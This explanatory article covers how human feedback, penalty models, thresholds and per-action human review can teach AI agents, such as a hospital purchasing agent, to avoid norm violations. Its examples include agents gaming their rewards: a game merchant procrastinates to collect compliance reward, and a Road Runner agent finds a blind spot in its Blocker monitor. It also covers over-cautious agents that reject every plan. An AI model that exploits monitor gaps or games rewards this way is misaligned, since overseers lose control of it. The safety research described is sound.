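# Scaling human feedback to teach AI systems to avoid norm-violating actions

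## What it means to learn norms from feedback

Learning norms from feedback trains AI systems to avoid actions that break a community's norms, the legal or social rules of conduct whose breach it disapproves of or punishes. People, or bodies with the authority to settle disputes, judge examples of what a system does or plans to do. A second model learns to predict those judgments, and developers then train the system on the predictions. The approach grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that helped turn raw language models into assistants such as ChatGPT. Judgments about norms cost money to collect, and the most useful ones concern acts that nobody wants carried out.

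Suppose a hospital hands its purchasing to an AI agent, a program that completes tasks by taking a series of actions with little supervision. The hospital needs a year's supply of surgical gloves. One supplier charges $100,000 and has the safety certificate the law requires. Another charges $80,000 but has no certificate, so the agent could save the hospital $20,000 by breaking the law.

Researchers describe such a choice with a few standard terms. The state is the situation at a given moment, which here means the two quotes, the budget and the boxes left in the storeroom. An action is one step the agent can take from there, such as emailing a supplier or placing an order. A plan is a sequence of actions that the agent has drawn up but not yet carried out. The policy gives the probability that the agent will take each action in each state. In a system built on a language model, the policy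 is the model, the state is the text it has received so far, and an action is the text it produces next. A reward is a number that scores a step, with higher numbers for better steps.

### From reinforcement learning to human feedback

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The agent acts, the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, and the training algorithm makes actions that led to high reward more likely in future. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give the goal as the policy with the highest expected value of

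r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count.

If the reward is dollars saved, the hospital's agent will learn to buy the uncertified gloves. The algorithm would be correctly maximizing a reward that the designers wrote without including the law. They could subtract a large penalty for uncertified goods, which would be enough for one known rule. But an experienced purchasing officer knows many things not to do, most of which she has never had to write down.

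Ordinary tasks raise a similar problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. People can recognise a well-scrambled egg but would struggle to define one as a formula over the robot's sensor readings, so the paper proposes learning the reward from people's choices. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces this idea to revealed preference theory, the branch of economics that infers people's goals from their behaviour, and credits the 2017 paper with popularising the method in its present form.

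Christiano and colleagues worked with Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then watched pairs of video clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long. For each pair, they marked which clip they preferred, that the two were equally good, or that they could not compare them. Each recorded judgment is a label, and a person who judges an agent's actions is an overseer.

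A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict the labels. It gives every behaviour a score r, and the scores of two behaviours A and B determine how likely an overseer is to prefer A:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

If the certified order scores 2 and the uncertified order 0.5, the predicted chance that an overseer prefers the certified one is 82%.

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other. Fitting the reward model means adjusting the scores until the predicted probabilities match the overseers' choices as closely as possible. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that an overseer answers at random, because people make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious.

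The agent then trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the predicted scores in place of a reward from the environment. This process repeated as overseers labelled the agent's new behaviour, the reward model trained on those labels, and the agent trained on the updated scores. Because the reward model could score every step, overseers gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. The experiments took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, for which the researchers had no reward function.

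By 2026 the method was a standard stage in building language models, though only one of several. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised February 2026) describes three kinds of training that follow a model's initial training on large amounts of text. Instruction tuning has the model imitate good answers. Preference tuning is the main use of human feedback. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a program to check answers, for instance in mathematics or coding. Liu and colleagues treat automatic checking as a complement to human feedback, because it works only where someone can verify an answer objectively, which is rarely possible for safety and tone.

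AI judges, models that label another model's behaviour in place of a person, now supply part of the data. Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is not publicly known. Companies still pay people to do this work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, dated June, lists "preference selection" among the tasks it gives to crowd workers. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September, Anthropic (2026) describes the goal of this later training as an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a written constitution.

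### Norms, preferences and laws

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) defines norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for various members in different situations. Members keep these rules in place by correcting, criticising, gossiping about or shutting out offenders, and sometimes by using violence.

The certificate rule is a legal norm. A legislature or regulator wrote it down, and an adjudicator (a person or body with recognised authority to decide whether an action broke a norm) can rule against the hospital. A social norm needs neither a written text nor an adjudicator. For example, the agent might ask a small local firm to prepare a detailed bid that the hospital will never accept, purely to push down the usual supplier's price. In many places no statute forbids this, but traders resent it,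 and the local firm may stop answering the hospital's emails. Some rules are both legal and social norms, such as which side of the road to drive on.

Social norms also change without anyone repealing them, because many people follow a norm only while they expect others to follow it too and to disapprove of those who don't. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that preference training fixes a model's standard when the labels are collected, and the deployed model keeps optimising for that standard even as norms change.

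A norm also differs from a preference. The hospital's finance director may prefer the cheaper gloves and still judge that buying them is forbidden. She is the final authority on what she prefers, but she can be wrong about what the law requires, and a regulator can correct her. When overseers disagree about taste, a developer can reasonably give each user what that user likes, but when they disagree about whether an order is illegal, someone has to decide which of them is right.

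How far existing training data contains norms is a matter of interpretation. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that current practice confuses people's judgments about a specific norm with their overall preferences, and that AI systems should meet the standards of their social role. An overseer who compares two chatbot replies is usually applying a criterion that someone gave her, such as which reply is more helpful, rather than reporting what she personally wants. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* takes up this argument and concludes that training on human feedback is better understood as fitting models to the standards of a particular context. On that reading, norm learning needs no new kind of data in principle, but it does need much more care over which standard the overseers apply and who the overseers are.

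Comparisons, however, rank behaviours without showing where the forbidden ones begin. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores, so scores of 12 and 10.5 yield the same 82% preference probability as scores of 2 and 0.5. An overseer who compares two illegal orders still picks one as better. Lambert makes the equivalent point about chatbots, where the answer that people choose may only be the less incorrect of the two. For norms, it therefore helps to collect absolute labels such as "forbidden" and to train a penalty model, which predicts whether an action would count as a violation and how serious it would be.

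### Why norms are harder to learn than tasks

Violations are rare in ordinary behaviour, so ordinary behaviour is poor material for teaching norms. In one robotics experiment, Christiano and colleagues trained agents on 700 human comparisons per task. If one purchasing plan in a thousand breaks a rule, 700 comparisons of randomly chosen pairs of plans would show an overseer a violation once or twice.

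More labels of common cases may not help either. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the trolley problem, in which a driver can let a train run into several people or divert it towards fewer. One possible reward function counts lives. Another forbids steering the train at anyone. If one track is always empty in training, or the train is already heading for the smaller group, both reward functions recommend the same choice every time, and no number of labels will reveal which one the overseer holds. They recommend different choices only when there are people on both tracks and more of them are ahead, which rarely happens. The hospital has the same problem if its cheapest supplier has always happened to hold a certificate, because "buy the cheapest" and "buy the cheapest certified" then fit its records equally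 well.

Norms are also harder to learn because they depend on context, whereas a backflip is the same movement whoever performs it. An order for uncertified gloves may be illegal if surgeons will wear them but lawful if cleaners will. Buying without competing bids may normally break procurement rules but be allowed in an emergency. Many norms apply only to people in certain roles, and they vary between cultures. A model that learns "avoid the second supplier" has learned the wrong rule, and to do better it needs facts that may not appear in the order.

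Another problem is safe exploration. A learning agent has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, and some of those results are harmful. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda, observes that common exploration methods choose some actions at random or treat untried actions as promising, and so do nothing to avoid dangerous ones. An agent exploring this way in a video game may lose a few points, but a robot helicopter may hit the ground. Designers can hard-code a rescue manoeuvre for the helicopter because they know in advance what could go wrong, but this gets harder as agents become more autonomous and their surroundings more complex. A person may also be unable to check every risky action, because there are too many or they happen too fast. Even a little prior knowledge can make exploration much safer, however. The agenda gives the example of someone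 who wants to learn about tigers and can buy a book about them instead of a tiger.

Ten years later, Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) find in *Safe-Support Q-Learning* that most methods of safe reinforcement learning still let agents enter unsafe states during training and only reduce how often it happens. Even safety critics, networks that estimate how risky an action is, need examples of unsafe outcomes to learn from. Lim and colleagues keep the agent close to a starting policy that they assume to be safe, which they build from an existing controller or from records with no unsafe steps. They acknowledge that an agent that never meets an unsafe outcome gets no explicit signal that separates safe from unsafe. An agent trained this way on the hospital's past lawful purchases would probably handle orders for gloves well, but it would have little to go on the first time the hospital needed something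 it had never bought.

Norm violations can be harder to detect than helicopter crashes, which are obvious and immediate. If the hospital buys uncertified gloves and no inspector checks, the violation may go unnoticed for years, while the reward reflects a saving of $20,000. Plain trial and error would then train the agent to break the rule. If the violation is discovered, it may be because a patient caught an infection.

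### Who judges, and what they judge

Feedback offers a way round this, because a person can condemn an act that nobody has performed. The contractors in 2017 judged behaviour that had already happened, which was harmless because it happened in a game or a simulator. For a purchasing agent with a real budget, the developers have to decide what to show the judge and who the judge should be.

The developers could have an overseer inspect the agent's actual orders before they go out. She would know the hospital and could ask questions, but she would see few violations and would have to be paid for every hour. Reddy and colleagues instead have people label hypothetical behaviour simulated by a model. Developers can then generate as many violations as they like, but the labels are useful only if the simulation resembles real purchasing and people judge imagined orders as they would real ones. An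 AI judge could apply written rules to thousands of orders an hour, though it might misread them. Or the developers could turn to courts, arbitrators and lawyers, who have an authority over the certificate rule that crowd workers lack, although courts rule only on disputes brought to them.

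## Turning labels into a penalty for a planned action

The hospital's agent needs a judgment on each order before placing it, but no overseer or court can rule on every plan the agent draws up. Developers therefore train a penalty model on the labels they have. The model predicts how likely a plan is to violate a norm and how serious the violation would be, and the agent weighs that prediction against the plan's value. This calculation is the same whether the labels come from crowd workers, AI judges or arbitrators.

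### What the penalty model learns

Developers can label either a single action in a particular state or a whole plan. Labels on single actions are enough for the certificate rule, because anyone who sees the order and the supplier's file can tell whether the order breaks it. Other norms apply to sequences of actions. For example, if the hospital must invite competing bids for purchases over $50,000, an agent could split one large purchase into ten small ones that each look lawful. An overseer would have to see the whole plan to notice the violation.

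Risk also builds up over a plan. If each of 100 steps has an independent 0.1% chance of breaking a norm, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained the best-known penalty model, called a cost model, on people's judgments of a chatbot's answers. Crowd workers first marked each answer as safe or harmful, and could choose "safe" only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked answers to the same question twice, once by helpfulness and once by harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed guide ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness. Separating the rankings made workers agree with each other more often, 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when one ranking had to cover both.

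The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model. To give the cost model the boundary that comparisons lack, the researchers imagined an answer exactly between safe and harmful, and gave it a cost of zero. When the Bradley–Terry formula compares a real answer of cost C with this imaginary one, it becomes

P(harmful) = exp(C) / [exp(C) + 1]

An answer with a cost of 0 has a 50% chance of being harmful. At −3 the chance is about 5%, and at −7 about 0.1%.

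Training looks for costs that fit both kinds of label. For a pair of answers in which workers ranked the first as more harmful, it minimises

−log σ(C₁ − C₂) − log σ(s₁C₁) − log σ(s₂C₂)

where σ(z) = 1 / [1 + exp(−z)], and s is +1 for an answer marked harmful and −1 for one marked safe. The first term is small when the model ranks the pair correctly. The other two are small when each answer falls on the correct side of zero. Both kinds of label turned out to be useful: when the researchers used the output of a plain safety classifier instead, the chatbot's harmlessness improved much less.

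A score of this kind mixes probability with severity, since a high score can reflect either a clear violation or a severe one. For a purchasing agent, it makes sense to predict the two separately. A missing signature and a contaminated batch of gloves may be equally likely, but the contaminated gloves are much worse. Multiplying the probability of a violation by the size of its penalty gives the expected penalty.

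### Three decision rules

Suppose the agent has three plans for its next glove order. Plan A saves the hospital $10,000 by using a new supplier whose certificate may not cover surgical gloves. Plan B saves $8,000 by using a supplier whose certificate is about to expire. Plan C saves $5,000 by renegotiating with the current supplier. The penalty model estimates the probability of a violation as 0.30 for A, 0.05 for B and 0.001 for C, and the developers have set the penalty for a violation at $40,000.

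One rule is to subtract the expected penalty from the task value and choose the plan with the highest result:

maximise V − pK

where V is the plan's value, p the probability of a violation and K the penalty. Plan A scores 10 − 12 = −2, B scores 8 − 2 = 6, and C scores 5 − 0.04 = 4.96, so the agent chooses B. The answer depends on the size of the penalty. A would win with any penalty below 8, and C with any penalty above about 61.

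Another rule is to forbid every plan whose probability of a violation exceeds a threshold τ, then choose the most valuable plan that remains:

maximise V, subject to p ≤ τ

With a threshold of 0.01, only C remains. A and B would stay forbidden however much money they saved.

The last rule limits the average cost over many decisions. It applies to the agent's whole policy:

maximise E[R], subject to E[C] ≤ d

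Here E[R] is the expected reward, E[C] the expected cost, and d the limit. Suppose the hospital faces the same choice repeatedly, counts each violation as a cost of 1, and sets d at 0.02. The best policy is then to choose B about 39% of the time and C otherwise, which gives an average value of 6.16.

To find such a policy, training algorithms usually introduce a Lagrange multiplier, a number λ that converts cost into units of reward. They then work with the single expression

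E[R] − λ(E[C] − d)

Training alternates between adjusting the policy to raise the value of this expression and adjusting λ, which goes up if the average cost is over the limit and down if it is under. In the glove example, λ settles at about 61, the penalty at which B and C are equally good. The third rule therefore amounts to the first, except that the developers choose how much violation they will tolerate and training sets the penalty.

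In all three formulas, the probability must be the probability of breaking the norm. A designer can easily substitute the probability of punishment by accident, for instance by training the penalty model on fines that the hospital has paid. Suppose inspectors catch and fine only one violation in ten. An agent that counts only fines would calculate an expected penalty of 0.1 × 0.30 × 40 = 1.2 for plan A, and would choose A with a score of 8.8.

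| Plan | Task value | Probability of violation | Score, counting every violation | Allowed at a threshold of 0.01? | Score, counting only fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.30 | −2 | No | 8.8 |
| B | 8 | 0.05 | 6 | No | 7.8 |
| C | 5 | 0.001 | 4.96 | Yes | 4.996 |

The developers could make up for the missing inspections by raising the penalty, which would have to exceed 80 for B to score higher than A. But the agent could then improve its score just as well by avoiding inspectors as by obeying the law. A safer target for the penalty model is idealised adjudication, the ruling a fair adjudicator would give if all relevant facts were known, whether or not anyone brings the case.

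### Safe RLHF and its successors

*Safe RLHF* applied the third rule to language models. Dai and colleagues first set a stricter goal, that the cost of every answer should be at most zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this for every possible answer, so they limited the expected cost instead. This limit is weaker because the average can stay under it while a few answers are very harmful.

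Researchers applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small open chatbot. From the second round on, they also attacked the model to find questions that still drew harmful answers, and added those questions to the training set. On the evaluation questions, the share of answers that crowd workers marked as harmful fell from 53% to 2.5%. Human raters also found the final model more helpful than the original.

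To test whether the adjustable multiplier improved results, the researchers trained seven other versions, each with a fixed weight on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Models trained with weights of 0.5 or less fell short on harmlessness, and those with weights of 5 or more fell short on helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 worked better, but GPT-4, which judged this comparison, still rated the adjustable version higher. A fixed penalty has to suit the whole of training, while an adjustable one can fall once the model has become safe enough. All these results concern single answers to single questions, whereas a purchasing agent takes many steps and the harm may come long after the order.

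Later work has changed most parts of the method. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends it to multimodal systems, which handle more than text, and gives the rule for updating the multiplier as

ln λ(new) = ln λ(old) + α · λ(old) · J

where J is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit and α sets the size of the step. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) addresses the expense of the original, which has to train a reward model, a cost model and the chatbot itself. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the trained chatbot unchanged and trades reward against cost while it generates an answer.

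Another weakness of the expected-cost limit is that training can produce a model that exceeds it. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a margin and a test. During training, they apply the limit to the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation, which makes the training target stricter than the limit requires. They then run the finished model on prompts not used in training and calculate an upper bound on its average cost. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model, and the developer can go back to the previous model.

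In 30 trials with a small model, the method never returned a model that exceeded the limit, although the researchers had allowed for a 10% failure rate. They also compared the method with Safe RLHF at five limits, running each once. Both methods met the three looser limits, but only the new method met the two strictest.

For norms, this guarantee is weaker than it sounds. It covers only the cost model's average score, so it doesn't cover harms that the cost model misses. Chittepu and colleagues also assume that users will send the same mix of prompts as in the test. They acknowledge that harmful prompts rarely seen in training may become common, and that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection.

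### Why rewarding compliance can backfire

Developers could also use the labels to reward the agent for complying, rather than penalizing it for violations. This doesn't affect a single choice between plans, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, but it matters when the agent can decide how long to keep going.

The restraining bolt, a technique from 2019, gives an agent extra reward whenever its behaviour satisfies a rule written in formal logic. This is a problem for norms that apply only in certain conditions. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), an account for general readers, gives the example of a car that must stop if there are pedestrians at a crossing. In logic, "if there are pedestrians, the car stops" is true whenever there are no pedestrians, so the car would get the reward on an empty road, and could get more by taking longer over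 the journey.

*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) describes a case in which no size of reward produces the right behaviour. A merchant in a simple computer game earns 50 points for each resource it gathers and 100 for each one it delivers to market. A norm forbids taking wood from trees, and the merchant receives r points for every step in which it does not break the norm. It can obey and deliver only ore, or take the wood as well and lose r once. It can also stay among bandits, trying and failing to escape, and collect r at every step until the game stops it and deducts 50 points.

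With a discount factor γ of 0.9, obeying beats taking the wood only if

r > 50 + 100γ⁶ ≈ 103.1

because the wood brings 50 points immediately and another 100 six steps later. But staying among the bandits earns the reward for five extra steps, so obeying beats staying only if r is below about 60.0. No number is both above 103.1 and below 60.0. A small reward leads the merchant to ignore the norm, and a large one leads it to procrastinate.

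Their solution, the normative restraining bolt, deducts points for each violation and gives none for compliance, so the merchant gains nothing by waiting. It also resets after each violation, because otherwise a merchant that had to cross one forbidden area would have no reason to avoid the next. To represent an exception, the researchers add back the points that the general rule deducts. When they banned taking wood but permitted it for a merchant that had none, the merchant took wood once and then stopped.

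Two penalties can also handle a norm that applies only after an agent has broken another. In one experiment, the merchant lost 5 points for entering a dangerous area and 120 if it then failed to hand over its goods to the bandits. The merchant handed over its goods when it was forced through the first dangerous area, and it avoided the second area.

The researchers found these penalties by trial and error. A year later, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan) calculated the smallest penalties that ensure compliance. For the same two norms, these were 2.9 and 67.7, so the earlier penalties were about 1.7 times as large as necessary. The calculation is slow. For another pair of norms, it took about two and a half hours, even though the game's map is small. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld,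 Engesser and Tappler, 2026) moved to Pac-Man, where the exact calculation is infeasible, and searched for suitable penalties by testing samples.

In these games, logical formulas define what counts as a violation. The experiments therefore show how penalties of a given size affect an agent, but they do not test how accurately a model could learn those penalties from people's labels.

### Price or prohibition

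Subtracting an expected penalty lets the agent weigh possible violations against a plan's benefits instead of prohibiting them, as a threshold does. One argument for a penalty is that almost every useful action carries some legal risk. The hospital's agent could avoid all risk only by buying nothing, which would itself breach the hospital's duty to its patients. If developers give legal risk a heavy but finite weight, the agent can keep the risk at an acceptable level, as a careful company does. A penalty can also be larger for more severe violations, and it still lets the agent compare plans when every available one breaks some norm.

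Without that flexibility, an agent can fail at its task. When Neufeld and colleagues gave the merchant in their game only a ban on dangerous areas, it circled near its home until time ran out, because the only route to market crossed a dangerous area. Strict rankings of norms can have a similar effect. According to the 2026 Pac-Man study, if some risk of breaking the most important norm is unavoidable, an agent may ignore its task and every lesser norm to reduce that risk slightly. The study proposes a softer ranking, in which a large improvement on a lesser norm can outweigh a tiny loss on a more important one.

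The case for prohibition is that a valuable enough plan can outweigh any penalty. If plan A were worth 20 instead of 10, its score would be 20 − 12 = 8, and the agent would choose it over B despite a 30% chance of breaking the law. Better agents will find more valuable plans, so a penalty that deters today's agents may not deter their successors. On this view, an agent should treat the law as a chess program treats the rules of chess, by considering only legal moves. A prohibition also removes the worst plans before the agent can search them for errors in the penalty model.

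Unlike a chess program, which can tell for certain whether a move is legal, a purchasing agent has only probabilities that a plan will break the law, so its prohibition needs a threshold. Developers could rule out any plan with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking any law, or any plan whose expected number of violations exceeds 0.001. A plan with a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing 100 violations passes the first limit but fails the second, since its expected number of violations is 0.005. Developers could also set separate limits for different laws, with perhaps one in a million for killing someone and a much looser limit for filing a form late.

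A threshold treats all the plans below it as equally lawful. With a threshold of 0.01, the agent would prefer a plan worth 5.1 with a 0.009 probability of a violation to plan C, which is worth 5 with a probability of 0.001. A threshold also needs a fallback rule for cases where no plan qualifies, and that rule has to compare violations, much as a penalty does.

In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little tested outright prohibition with an agent that learned to shop in a simulated supermarket by watching others who followed the norms. If the agent had seen only one action in a given state, it treated that action as compulsory. If it had seen several, it could choose among them but treated all others as forbidden. It then learned the task without violating any norms. However, the method assumes that every action has its intended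 result, and Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an action the agent never saw may be inefficient rather than norm-violating.

Developers can combine penalties with a filter on actions. In *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld (2023) tests both methods on simple computer games. The filter removes actions that would break a norm just before the agent acts, or allows the least bad one if they all would. The other method trains the agent with penalties, using the kind of penalty function that *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) defines over states and actions. Neufeld concludes that each method is effective but flawed, and that they work best together.

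The glove example supports that conclusion. A threshold of 0.10 rules out plan A even if it is worth 20, and the expected penalty then favours B over C. The threshold prevents the agent from accepting a likely violation in return for a high-value outcome, and the penalty makes it account for the smaller risks that remain. Using both suits norms whose violations differ widely in severity, provided that developers reserve the strictest limits for the gravest harms.

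### Rare violations and over-caution

All three rules need well-calibrated probabilities. If the model gives each of many plans a 1% chance of being a violation, about one in a hundred of them should be violations. Ordinary accuracy is a poor measure of this. The final cost model that Dai and colleagues used for evaluation correctly classified about 86% of answers as safe or harmful and correctly ranked about 70% of pairs. A model could match those figures and still confuse a risk of 1 in 100 with one of 1 in 10,000.

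Small labeling errors matter more when the agent rejects plans above a threshold than when it subtracts an expected penalty. Suppose overseers mark every real violation as forbidden but also mark 1% of lawful plans as forbidden by mistake. A penalty model that predicts their labels perfectly will then give plan C a probability of about 0.011 instead of 0.001. A threshold of 0.01 now rules out every plan, so the agent buys no gloves. If the agent subtracts the expected penalty instead, B scores 5.6 and C scores 4.6, so its choice does not change. Subtraction would be just as sensitive to labeling errors if the penalty were 40,000 instead of 40, because even a tiny error in the probability would then outweigh the value of any plan.

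The choice of training examples can also distort the probabilities. Suppose only one plan in a thousand is a violation in real use, but developers make violations half of the training examples to compensate for their rarity. A plan that the model scores at 30% then has a true probability of only about 0.04%, assuming that violations in training resemble those in real use and that lawful plans do too. The developers can correct for this if they know how common violations are in real use. If they forget to, or guess wrongly, the agent may reject most of its lawful options.

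One way to handle uncertainty is to act on a pessimistic estimate of the risk, as Chittepu and colleagues do with average cost. This guards against risks the penalty model misses, but it makes the agent more cautious wherever labels are scarce. For example, the agent would treat a new supplier as dangerous because no overseer had yet judged an order from it.

Confirming that violations are very rare takes many labels. If overseers examine 3,000 randomly chosen plans from a group and find no violations, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. To be equally confident that it is below 1 in 10,000, they would have to examine about 30,000 plans and find no violations.

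## Human review of each action and what it costs

The most direct way to get labels is to have an overseer check every action before the agent carries it out. If the hospital's agent tried to order uncertified gloves, the overseer would block the order, preventing the violation and producing a label for the penalty model.

The overseer judges the actual order, so nobody has to ask whether a simulation resembles real purchasing. She can open the supplier's file, phone the supplier, or ask whether surgeons or cleaners will wear the gloves. She can also recognise a new kind of violation, which a penalty model trained on past cases may miss. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) compared her to the safety driver in a self-driving car, who takes the wheel when the software is about to make a mistake. They argued that for agents that learn purely by trial and error, having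 a person ready to intervene was then the only way to prevent every catastrophe.

Human review of each action works only if the action can wait. An order for gloves can sit in a queue for an hour, but many automated decisions cannot. The violation also has to be visible in the action under review. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information a person needs to judge an agent's action may lie outside that action. This happens when a large purchase is split into ten small orders.

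### Trial without Error

Saunders and colleagues tested human review on three Atari games. At each step the agent proposed an action, and one of the researchers, acting as overseer, either allowed it or replaced it with a safe one. The agent was also penalized for each blocked action. The researchers counted an action as catastrophic if the overseer would never accept it, even from a beginner. For example, a learner driver may drive slowly but must never hit a pedestrian.

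Nothing in an Atari game is catastrophic, so the researchers chose one outcome to forbid in each game. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level, which mostly means keeping away from the Coyote. A player can avoid each of these outcomes at the last moment, so the overseer needed no skill at the games.

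The overseer watched for about 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to predict which actions the overseer would block. The Blocker took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training, with the game at full speed. To avoid missing a catastrophe, the researchers first set its threshold so low that it also blocked many safe actions, then raised the threshold until the agent could learn the game.

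Agents with no oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the overseer and then the Blocker in place, the agents in Pong and Space Invaders caused none and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

The researchers also trained agents that received a large penalty for each catastrophe but whose actions nobody blocked once the human had left. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the most an agent could win in a whole game. These agents still caused catastrophes at a low rate in all three games, and the rate did not seem to be falling toward zero. In Pong, the cause was forgetting, because an agent that avoids the bottom of the screen stops getting examples of what happens there, and further training gradually overwrites what it learned. Even after one agent had mastered the game, its probability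 of taking a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and 0.3.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, found a similar gap between penalising immoral actions and blocking them. They placed agents in 25 text adventure games and gave some of them perfect information about which actions were immoral. Subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each immoral action cut the average immorality score from 3.13 to 1.26. Lowering the agent's value estimates for immoral actions enough that it almost never chose them cut the score to 0.13. The agents made about the same progress either way, although none averaged more than 4% of the available game score. A larger penalty might have narrowed the gap.

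### How the Road Runner Blocker failed

In Road Runner, an agent can earn more points by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the first level than by moving on to the second, which takes a long time to master. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the Coyote to kill it. That position looks different from the rest of the game, which is probably why the Blocker failed to detect the danger. Deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight.

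Training in effect searched for the Blocker's mistakes, so the agent did not need to understand the Blocker to get past it. The agent tried many actions at random, the Blocker failed to stop one of them, and the extra points reinforced that action.

The researchers then looked through the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker and found errors in the labels. They spent 20 minutes correcting them and retrained the Blocker. The death rate fell about twentyfold, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

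The Pong Blocker, by contrast, stopped every catastrophe by agents with different designs, including an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. But Pong's rule depends only on where the paddle is. Procurement law is much more like Road Runner, where deaths can happen in many ways.

### Why better behaviour makes labels dearer

Saunders and colleagues give a formula for the human time that a Blocker needs:

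C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time a person takes to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophe, and N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs in its training data. For Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which comes to about 4.4 hours.

The total was low because an agent new to Pong makes mistakes constantly. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that behaved this well, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days of continuous watching.

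Human oversight also takes longer when catastrophes are hard to reach. In Montezuma's Revenge, another Atari game, a character can die by walking off a ledge, and an agent of that time might have needed 100 million frames to find every room with a ledge. Saunders and colleagues estimated that overseeing it would take at least a year. They concluded that their method would not scale to other Atari games, let alone richer environments.

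A purchasing agent built on a modern language model is more like the experienced Pong player than the beginner. Suppose one in 10,000 of its actions breaks a norm, and an overseer needs ten seconds to judge each action. If she labels 100,000 randomly chosen actions, she will work for about 278 hours and find about ten violations. If a Blocker for this agent needed 120 examples of violations, as the one for Pong did, she would need about 3,300 hours to find them, or more than a year and a half of full-time work.

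Checking that an agent is safe takes less time than teaching it. Showing that its violation rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 labels with no violations, or 83 hours at ten seconds per label. But the agent has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. An agent with a true rate of 1 in 20,000 still has a 78% chance of at least one violation in 30,000 actions. An audit that allows one violation needs about 47,000 labels, or 132 hours.

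### What labels cost

*AI Trainer Salary*, a guide from Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI models, puts average pay in the industry at $31 an hour in early 2026, with a range from $12 to more than $200. Specialists cost more. Fortune (2026) reports that Mercor hired 30,000 contractors in 2025 and lists average pay of $86 an hour on its website. Mercor's advertisement *Expert Model Trainer* offers $50 to $140 an hour. Radiologists can earn up to $375, according to a Ben's Bites summary of a Financial Times profile.

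| Goal, if 1 action in 10,000 is a violation | Labels | Hours | Wages at $31 an hour | Wages at $86 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find about 10 violations | 100,000 | 278 | $8,600 | $23,900 |
| Find about 120 violations | 1,200,000 | 3,333 | $103,000 | $287,000 |
| Show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 83 | $2,600 | $7,200 |

The developer also pays the recruiter. Sacra, an investment research firm, reports that contractors receive 60–70% of Mercor's gross revenue, so an expert who earns $86 an hour costs the developer roughly $125 to $145 an hour. Finding each violation then costs between $3,400 and $4,000. A large AI company could easily afford this for one important rule, but the hospital has hundreds of rules, and some are broken far less often than once in 10,000 actions.

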